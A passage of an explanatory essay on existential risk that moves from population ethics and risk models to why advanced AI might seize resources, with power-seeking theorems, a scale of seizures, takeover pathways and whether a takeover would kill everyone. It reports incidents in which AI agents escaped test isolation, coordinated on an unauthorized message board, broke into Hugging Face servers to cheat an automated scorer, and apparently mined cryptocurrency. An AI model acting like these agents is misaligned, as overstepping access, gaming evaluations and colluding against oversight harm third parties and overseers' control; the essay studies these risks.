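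The strict view has trouble with terminal catastrophes that people survive. A permanent dictatorship would change who met whom and which children were born, so most of its later subjects would owe their existence to it. If their lives were bleak but still worth living, the strict view implies that the dictatorship harmed none of them. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and many philosophers consider it a serious fault in such views. Some people respond that creating a miserable life is bad even though creating a happy one is not good. A permanent regime that made most lives miserable could then be much worse than extinction, although both are terminal.

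The main alternative is the total view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. It supports Parfit's ranking but also has the awkward consequence that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Leigh acknowledges that the total view has difficulties but finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value. On Bostrom's figures, even someone who gave each possible life only a thousandth of the weight of an existing one would find the second difference over a thousand times greater than the first.

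Some reasons to regret extinction, such as the debt to past generations that Ord mentions and the end of all art and science, do not involve adding up possible lives. They could make the second difference the greater one even for someone who gave no weight to creating happy people, though nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

### How long the future would last

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) accepts nearly all of Bostrom's moral assumptions but challenges his factual one. Many people who call existential risk an overwhelming priority also believe the risk is very high, perhaps 20 per cent this century. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, shows that if the risk stays that high, humanity has little future to save.

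In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same value and carries the same risk, r, of extinction. At 20 per cent, humanity has a 0.8 chance of surviving this century, a 0.64 chance of surviving the next as well, and so on. The expected number of centuries that it survives is:

0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... = (1 − r) / r = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

At Bostrom's billion people per century, four centuries contain four billion lives instead of 10^16. Avoiding extinction this century would secure the century itself and an average of four more, or five billion lives. Bostrom's risk reduction of 10^-8, if it applied to this century alone, would then save about 50 lives in expectation instead of 100 million. To expect close to 10^16 lives, one has to believe that the risk will average at most about one in ten million per century.

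The model also implies, surprisingly, that halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more danger but protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century.

Thorstad considers several ways the future could be more valuable. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20 per cent, but nearly 50,000 times when it is 0.2 per cent. Without growth, and with a starting risk of 20 per cent, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five ninths of the value of the present century.

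The most promising reply is the time of perils hypothesis, often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity is in a dangerous period in which its technology has outrun its ability to manage it, and the risk will fall to a very low level if people survive. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent under different versions of the hypothesis.

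| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The benefit is large only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent daily chance of dying. For the first, the danger lasts only a weekend, so it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. The second faces it for a year, will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

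Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in risk. Greater political unity would help, but even a country with only 5 per cent of the world's population would, after uniting with all the others, have just 20 times as many people to protect. Wealthier societies may spend more on safety, but safety technology can create dangers too. A system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a superintelligence that controlled the Earth.

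Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. This is a large omission, because many of the people Thorstad criticises think that AI accounts for most of the risk. If humanity has to get through the arrival of superintelligence only once, the risk need not recur every century, as the simplest model assumes it does. But the danger would remain after one successful system if people could keep building others that might fail.

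The expected future can be long even if we aren't sure that the risk will fall. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that the risk will stay at 20 per cent per century for ever, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will drop to 0.01 per cent after two centuries. The expected number of centuries is then about 644, and all but four of them come from the chance that the risk drops. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the researcher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. In an online discussion, Thorstad agreed that even a one in a million chance of a strong time of perils makes reducing the risk astronomically valuable on many assumptions. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 lives a 0.01 per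 cent chance of being right, which still leaves 10^48 lives in expectation.

Thorstad's argument therefore preserves Parfit's ranking but makes it much less certain how much larger the second difference is than the first. At a constant 20 per cent risk per century and today's population, the four expected centuries contain about 33 billion lives, so the second difference is only about four times the first. Accounting for the time survivors would need to recover would lower that ratio further. A ratio close to Bostrom's million requires a long and safe future, which may be unlikely.

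### How people rank the two differences

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third.

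The main experiment randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. One replaced people with zebras, and another made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe. In the "utopia" version, survivors would recover and people would then live for a very long time in a world better than today's in every way. Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who called existential risk their most important cause. The table shows the percentage who thought the second difference was greater, as Parfit did.

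| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they answered without a prompt. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focus on the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the long term. The zebra and sterilisation results support the first claim, since both make it easier to look past the deaths, although the sterilisation effect was not statistically significant among Americans. The reminder supports the second claim, but half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit after reading it. The utopia version guarantees both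 a full recovery and a wonderful future, which goes much further than a reminder. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, participants on average expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, so many of them may reject Parfit's ranking because they doubt his premises.

The first result held up in the American and student samples. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports later surveys that asked how much priority people give to preventing extinction, but did not repeat the comparison. In the United States and China, between 66 and 70 per cent of participants said extinction within a century would be bad. The median American put its probability at 5 per cent and thought it would have to reach 30 per cent before prevention became society's top priority. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40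 per cent. In one experiment, Americans who first considered a threat to a city of a million people lowered the required probability from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they were no more willing to put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare or education.

### What a government should spend

Most voters evidently don't share Bostrom's priorities. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify much more prevention without relying on those priorities. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and use published estimates to put the risk of one from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at about 1.85 per cent over a decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one during that decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

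They consider a ten-year programme that includes better protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a global catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the population, this would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of this benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

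The weakest number is the 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. On these cautious assumptions the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the margin for error is modest. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

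They also think the argument from future generations proves too much. A government that accepted it would have reason to cut pensions, medical care and parks to reduce existential risk by minute amounts, and voters would soon remove it. They believe ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much, because the cheapest measures for saving present lives are often the best for preventing extinction, and each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future. Halving either probability removes half a percentage point of existential risk, but halving the other afterwards removes only a quarter of a point.

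The distinction between terminal and endurable catastrophes would still affect how a government divided its budget. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 per cent and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1 per cent, which implies that about one such war in 50 would be terminal. Someone who cared mainly about terminal outcomes would therefore move money from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics. They would also spend far more on refuges, which save few lives in a disaster but might allow humanity to rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would set spending on refuges according to what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. Five dollars from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

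Shulman and Thornley's argument works best for measures that require little sacrifice from people now alive. It gives less guidance if the only reliable way to avoid an AI takeover is to delay advanced AI for decades. They acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive present people of new medicines and other benefits. Whether such a delay is worthwhile could depend almost entirely on how much weight one gives to future generations.

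### Why institutions underinvest

If so much prevention is worthwhile even for people now alive, it is puzzling that governments do so little of it. Leigh's lecture offers an economist's explanation. It begins with a standard formula for social welfare, to which Leigh adds a term for survival:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

E again stands for expected value, c is consumption at time t, u is the well-being it brings, and ρ is the discount rate. S is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. In an endurable catastrophe, c falls and later recovers, whereas extinction sets S to 0 permanently. A permanent dictatorship would leave S at 1, so the formula would show the loss only if u also depended on things other than consumption.

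Leigh gives five reasons why institutions spend too little on keeping S at 1:

- Future people have the most to lose, but they cannot vote, buy insurance or sue.
- Every country benefits when one country reduces the risk, so each is tempted to let the others pay.
- Companies and states profit from more powerful technology, while the benefits of safeguards go largely to others.
- There are no past extinctions of humanity from which to estimate the risk, and some dangers may be ones that nobody has imagined.
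- Successful prevention is invisible, so politicians get more credit for responding to a crisis than for avoiding one.

Only the first reason requires giving weight to people who do not exist yet. The others also apply to endurable disasters. Leigh points out that many rich countries lacked protective equipment and testing capacity when COVID-19 arrived, despite warnings from several earlier epidemics. Leigh also cites the economist Charles Jones, whose baseline model gives no value to future generations and still justifies spending more than 8 per cent of GDP each year on reducing existential risk from AI. Some versions of the model justify 1 per cent. So the underinvestment Leigh describes is a failure by the standards of people now alive, as Shulman and Thornley also argue.

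Leigh wants governments to ask how each new technology affects the chance of extinction, as well as jobs and growth. If a technology doubled both a country's income and the risk of extinction, GDP would reflect only the higher income.

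## Why an AI might seize resources, and what limits the damage

AI accounts for much of the danger that Leigh, Shulman and Thornley want governments to reduce. In their calculations, they assume that an AI might cause a catastrophe but don't explain why it would. The usual explanation is that an AI could do almost any job better with more energy, matter and computing power, and people hold most of what is within reach, so it might take these resources without hating people.

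### Why almost any goal needs resources

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have reasons to keep themselves running, protect their goals from change and gather resources, whatever their designers built them to do. An AI can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, and it will stop pursuing its present goals if they change. Bostrom developed the idea in another 2012 paper. He calls a goal convergent if achieving it would help with many different final goals (things an agent wants for their own sake) in many different situations.

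*Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs, energy to run those computers, and matter to build more of them. But an AI that aimed to do nothing, for example, would have little use for money, so Bostrom claims only that resources help with a wide range of goals.

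The argument also relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any final goal. If this is right, making an AI more intelligent won't by itself make it care about the people whose resources it takes.

To cause a catastrophe, an AI that wanted resources would also have to be able to get them, and Bales and colleagues give three reasons why it might succeed. It might be far more capable than people at useful tasks such as persuasion, investment or weapons design. Software is easy to copy, so AIs might become numerous enough to hold great power collectively, even if none was exceptional. And people might hand over power voluntarily, for example by letting AI control an army's drones. The AIs could then harm people by taking the resources they live on, or by disempowering them so that they could not interfere. Developers might release such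 a system anyway because they doubted the danger, feared falling behind a competitor, or saw it behave well in tests and did not know that this would change after release.

### A mathematical version

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument into a simple model. It works as follows:

1. The universe consists of n separate regions, each of which is in some state.
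2. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there. Its actions may use up resources or produce new ones.
3. When the agent stops, its score is U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + ... + Uₙ(sₙ). Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ is the value that the agent gives to that state.
4. The agent follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest score.

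"Resources" can mean energy, matter, technology, or the means to reach a distant region. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its score.

Suppose people live in one region, h, and the agent is indifferent to what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action a cheap lunch if it eventually returns everything the agent puts in and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Their first theorem is that if h offers a cheap lunch that is compatible with an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from h, so the agent loses nothing by taking them.

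The other two theorems give conditions under which every optimal strategy takes something from h. Let u be the best score the agent can get from the other regions without resources from h, and u′ a score it can reach with them. Let d be the largest difference that the state of h can make to the agent's score. The agent will take resources from h if:

u′ − u > d

For an indifferent agent d is zero, so any improvement elsewhere is enough to make it take the resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that u is 100 and u′ is 130. The agent takes the resources even if d is 20. If d is 40, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may or may not leave the region alone.

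These theorems prove only that the agent takes something, which might be very little. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe, to show how it could take nearly everything. Each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

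Suppose that region h contains 0101, a pattern its inhabitants like, and that the only other region contains 0000. If the agent leaves h alone, it must burn two digits of its own region to turn the other two into 1s. If it is indifferent to h, it can burn all four digits there and turn 0000 into 1111. Caring about a region protects its inhabitants only if the agent wants roughly what they want. An agent that valued 1s in both regions equally would burn three of the six 0s to change the other three, which would destroy the pattern in h and leave no 0s in either region.

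In this model, the agent leaves a region alone only if taking its resources requires too much effort, the agent has no better use for them, or it values the region's present state enough. Plentiful resources elsewhere do not protect the region. The physicist Frank Tipler suggested that powerful AIs would leave people alone because the universe contains so much else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI could mine the asteroids and also strip the Earth, if the Earth's resources were worth the effort. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and its plants and other living things store about a hundred million joules.

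Trade might restrain an AI for a time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade with people as long as trade gained it more resources than force would. They think this is likely only while the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

The model makes large simplifications, most of which the paper acknowledges. The agent finds the best possible strategy, which no real system could do. It stands outside the world it acts on, so nobody can switch it off unless the modeller adds that possibility. The model also does not represent competition with other powerful agents in any detail. The result therefore applies only if an AI pursues its goals very effectively and meets little resistance.

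### Objections

Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that such theorems do little to support fears of a catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that the existing theorems depend on special assumptions about an agent's goals or surroundings, including the separate regions in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. He tries to avoid these assumptions by asking which of two positions an agent with unknown goals would probably choose.

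Tarsney counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes. He proves, for several definitions of "wider range", that an agent with random goals will tend to prefer more power. But many pairs of positions can't be ranked this way. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leave each of the others at a sixth.

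| Agent's goals | If it can rule out one outcome | If it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good, one is bad | 100% chance of a good outcome | 83% |
| One outcome is good, three are bad | 33% | 50% |

An agent whose goals are easy to satisfy prefers the first position, and one whose goals are hard to satisfy prefers the second. Nobody can say which position an agent would treat as more powerful without knowing something about its goals.

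This difficulty largely disappears near absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome. No agent that maximises expected value could do better than having absolute power, and many would accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. In a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rarely succeeds, Tarsney thinks the argument may predict very little. The argument is therefore much stronger for a total seizure, which nobody has seen, than for the small thefts that researchers can observe today.

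Other objections concern the goals that real AIs will have. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that only some of Bostrom's proposed goals are convergent, and he does not think power is one of them. But he assumes that an AI's goals are random, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that training and human intentions will shape the goals of real systems. Bales and colleagues agree that both sides should pay more attention to the goals AIs are likely to have. Training can make an AI either less or more inclined to seek resources than a random goal would.

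Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that an AI with general intelligence would reflect on its goals and give up senseless ones. Bales and colleagues reply that intelligent people have pursued goals that threatened large parts of humanity without giving them up. Another objection is that designers control what they build and that disasters are bad for business. But training can reward the wrong thing. In one well-known case, designers rewarded an AI for collecting targets in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

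The researcher Eric Drexler argues that developers can build advanced AI without goals of this sort. This would avoid the problem if everyone did it, but companies have a commercial reason to build systems that pursue goals, because they are useful. Peter Salib argues that an AI may be unable to control the goals of an improved successor, so it has some of the same reasons for caution that people do. An AI that had stolen computing power might therefore hesitate to use it to train a more intelligent system, which could slow its progress from a small seizure to a large one.

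These objections make it doubtful that every capable AI would seize resources, particularly when it could gain only a little and might lose everything if people caught it. But none of them rules out that an AI would do so.

### Four levels of seizure

The damage from a seizure depends on what the AI takes and on who can still take it back.

| Level | What the AI holds | Likely damage | Who can reverse it | Class |
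|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computing time or money | Losses to particular owners | The owner, a bank or the police | Local, endurable |
| 2 | Assets that people cannot easily recover | Continuing losses, and a base for further seizures | Several governments and companies together | Usually local, endurable |
| 3 | Infrastructure that people depend on | Shortages, possibly with mass deaths | Governments and operators, at great cost | Local or global, endurable if people regain or rebuild it |
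| 4 | Effectively everything | Everyone's prospects depend on the AI | Nobody, unless the AI fails or gives up control | Usually terminal |

The first two levels differ in who controls the assets, not in how much they are worth. An AI that moved a billion dollars into an account that a bank could freeze would be at the first level. An AI with only a million dollars, but copies of itself running on hidden computers in twenty countries, would be at the second. Its theft would do less immediate harm, but deleting one copy would not stop it, because any surviving copy could start again.

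At the third level, people may be unable to stop the AI without hurting themselves. For example, it might run the power grid, payment system and warehouses of a large country. Engineers could disconnect it, but electricity and food deliveries would stop until they had a replacement. A week-long outage would be a severe emergency for the country. If the outage were worldwide and lasted two years, billions of people might starve. Even this would probably be endurable by Bostrom's 2002 definition if survivors regained control of what was left.

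People may have given the AI much of this infrastructure willingly. This becomes a seizure if they ask for it back and the AI refuses. A society that has kept its manual controls and trained staff can take back a system that it would otherwise have to leave in place.

The fourth level is an AI takeover. On Greaves's test, it is terminal unless people have a good chance of regaining control or the AI uses its power well. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) assume for their analysis that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, though they acknowledge that this is contestable. The effect on human lives then depends on what the AI does with the planet.

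### What moves a seizure to a higher level

Barrett and Baum list six conditions that must all hold before a self-improving AI causes a catastrophe:

- Superintelligence is possible by this route.
- Somebody builds an AI that can begin the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Its designers fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not develop safe goals on its own.
- Nobody can deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

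This route to catastrophe requires all six conditions to hold. Barrett and Baum don't estimate probabilities, but if each condition independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all six holding would be about 26 per cent. The conditions are probably linked, though, since an AI clever enough to escape containment would also be harder to deter, and this would make the combined chance higher.

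Most ways to stop a seizure from growing are forms of containment. Developers can restrict what an AI can reach. People can improve their own abilities enough to keep up, though this may take longer than building the AI. Other AIs can also stop it, which Barrett and Baum call AI enforcement, but only if they are both able and motivated to do so. The first AI to gain a large lead may prevent any equal from appearing. Rival AIs could also cooperate against people, or fight one another and destroy things that people need.

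Each of these defences becomes less reliable as an AI becomes more capable, but the danger does not simply rise with the amount the AI controls. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger find that different catastrophes dominate at different levels of AI power. They use "catastrophe" to mean human extinction or the end of civilisation, a narrower meaning than usual.

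| Stage of AI | What it can do | Typical catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Excels at particular tasks and cannot improve itself | Infrastructure accidents, swarms of killer drones, attacks on automated weapons, help for bioterrorists |
| Young | Somewhat exceeds human ability and must fight for its survival | Killing people to gain power, causing a disaster in order to escape, blackmail with a doomsday weapon |
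| Mature | Controls the Earth and possibly much of the galaxy | Turning everything into a useless product, misunderstanding human happiness, conflict with another AI, breaking down |

A narrow AI could therefore cause a terminal catastrophe without seizing much. If malicious software containing such an AI reached the systems that control nuclear weapons, it could do global damage by affecting only a few of them. A young AI might cause a disaster because it had too few resources and was trying to escape. Turchin and Denkenberger think the danger is greatest between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs achieve global power, and falls afterwards. But by then people may have lost the means to reverse anything. A mature AI that broke down could still be deadly to a population that depended on it.

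### Seizures that have already happened

The largest documented case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

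In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model.

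The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took complete control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained passwords, similar credentials and some internal data. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Separately, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

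Their aim was narrow. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they set out to cheat. They already had a way to produce the right answers but expected the scorer to check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did nothing for the agents' scores, as OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

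This is fairly good evidence for a mild form of the instrumental argument. Nobody told the agents to take over servers, and they did it because they thought it would help with something else. OpenAI reports that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Their behaviour fits Omohundro's prediction about self-preservation less well, because some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

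The incident also weakens the hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during one period of the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in, even though they recognised that doing so was unethical and outside their task. Most were copies of the same model, so the incident is weaker evidence of how rival systems from different companies would behave.

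The seizure was at the first level of the scale above. The agents ran inside OpenAI's own evaluations, so OpenAI could end them by stopping the tests. It did so after a security alert on 19 July, and later locked away the research model and delayed some training. But the attack on Hugging Face had already faded by 13 July, mainly because many agents had reached the end of their runs and had learned nothing useful about the scorer from the break-in. OpenAI had tried to restore order in early July by rebuilding the affected system, which erased a previous message board, but the agents had made another by 8 July.

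Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances. They had six days and relied heavily on AI to read the records, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced errors. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also broke into real systems during testing. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

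A smaller case is a more literal example of resource seizure, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an AI agent called ROME, reports that Alibaba's security systems detected suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected a human intruder or a configuration error. They then matched the traffic to periods when the agent was running code, and concluded that it had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. No one had prompted the agent to do this, and its task did not require it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team tightened its restrictions and changed the training.

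*Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" but does not explain how mining would have helped with any task. Commenters on a forum post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, quote a later statement, attributed to Alibaba, that a model investigating unusual processor use simulated a cryptocurrency miner as a test case, inside a sealed environment and with no effect outside it. The two accounts can't both be right if they describe the same event. One commenter suspects that another model was responsible, which the team was using to produce training material for ROME. The case may show an AI taking computing power for itself, or only an AI misunderstanding its instructions.

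In both incidents, the companies still owned the computers the AIs ran on. They could revoke access, rebuild systems and change the training, and they did not depend on the AIs for electricity or food. An AI at the second level would have copies beyond its developer's reach, and one at the third could make an attempt to remove it more damaging than the original theft. The ease with which OpenAI ended its tests is therefore poor evidence that people could reverse a larger seizure. The break-in also does not show that the agents were seeking lasting control, since all the evidence suggests that most of them were trying to pass a test.

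## Whether a complete seizure of resources would kill everyone

People could take back anything held by the agents that broke into Hugging Face. An AI at the fourth level would hold effectively everything, and whether people survived would depend on what it did with the planet. Researchers who agree that such a takeover would be a disaster disagree about whether anyone would survive it. Some think extinction is almost certain, and others think survival is more likely than not.

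### An AI with no interest in people

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares gives three reasons why an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people would kill everyone once it had the power.

The first reason is that living things contain energy. Animals eat plants and one another for fuel, and an AI could burn them all. It could use this energy as well as the Sun's, so the Sun's far greater supply would not protect them. Soares had already argued this with Benson-Tilsen in their 2016 paper.

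The gain would be small, though. On that paper's figures, the living things on a square metre of land store about ten days' worth of sunlight. Across all the world's land, that is roughly 1.5 × 10^22 joules, which the Sun emits in about 40 millionths of a second. The biosphere would therefore be useful fuel only at the start, before the AI had captured much of the Sun's output. Soares thinks even a brief head start would be worth having, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

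The second reason is that the AI might surround the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere). The Earth would then freeze, even if the AI had no use for anything on it. One commenter doubted that the solar system contains enough material, and another suggested the other inner planets as a source. Mercury, Venus and Mars contain enough for a shell nearly three centimetres thick at Mercury's distance from the Sun, and a far smaller screen would darken the Earth.

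The third reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to compete with the first even if humanity couldn't. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to watch them all forever or secure every machine against an unknown rival. Another commenter suggested that the AI could destroy humanity's technology instead, since eight billion people without computers wouldn't build a superintelligence soon. Most of them would probably die anyway, because they depend on global supply chains for food.

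Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, considers a fourth danger much more important than the Dyson sphere. Rapid industrial growth could ruin the Earth's climate as a by-product. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a rough calculation shows how quickly this could become lethal:

1. People now use about 20 trillion watts. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, or 6,000 times as much.
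2. Suppose an AI's factories on Earth ran on nuclear fusion and doubled their energy use every year. Starting from today's total, they would give off as much heat as the absorbed sunlight in under 13 years.
3. The planet would have to radiate twice as much heat to stay in balance. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the temperature would rise by about 19 per cent, from an average of 15°C to nearly 70°C.
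4. A tenth of that extra heat, which the factories would reach after about nine years, would warm the planet by about 7°C.

The calculation leaves out changes in clouds, ice and greenhouse gases, which could make the warming worse. It also assumes that the factories stay on Earth. An AI that moved them into space early would do much less damage, but an indifferent AI would move them only if that suited its own plans.

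### How little it would cost to spare people

In a comment on Soares's essay, Christiano accepts that an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but puts the chance nearer to 50 per cent than 99 per cent. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's total resources by only between a billionth and a trillionth. Energy from the biosphere is negligible even compared with that. A powerful AI could also guard against human rivals using few resources. Carl Shulman, who agrees with nearly all of Christiano's comment, points out that several superintelligent guards for every living person would not take much more resources than feeding that person.

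Christiano argues that if sparing people would take so small a share of an AI's resources, even a very faint preference for them to live or die would decide which happened. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and human societies devote far more than a trillionth of their resources to things most people care little about, such as protecting wildlife or respecting gods few of them believe in.

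Yudkowsky, who has worked with Soares for many years, answered a similar argument in 2024. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development had said that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024), he calculates that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light:

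πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

R is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would give up that fraction of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would not give it to a stranger who asked.

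People could not expect to buy the sunlight either. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky accepts this, but it only compares trading with not trading, and a superintelligence could also take what it wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person fed by a certain amount of sunlight can do work worth $10 to the AI, and a machine powered by the same sunlight can do work worth $1,000. The AI gains more by taking the sunlight. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after the invention of the car, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

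Yudkowsky also expects at least one AI to want all the sunlight it can get. If a company built a superintelligence that was content with a single solar panel, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. Several AIs with such limited goals would not protect the Earth either, unless they were willing and able to restrain one that wanted more.

Yudkowsky's fraction lies within Christiano's range, so the two men agree that sparing people would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. But Yudkowsky counts a share of one star's light, while Christiano counts a share of everything the AI could ever obtain, of which the sunlight is practically nothing. Keeping people alive could take even less energy than the hole in Yudkowsky's sphere lets through. He notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, about five millionths of the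 sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### What a delay would cost

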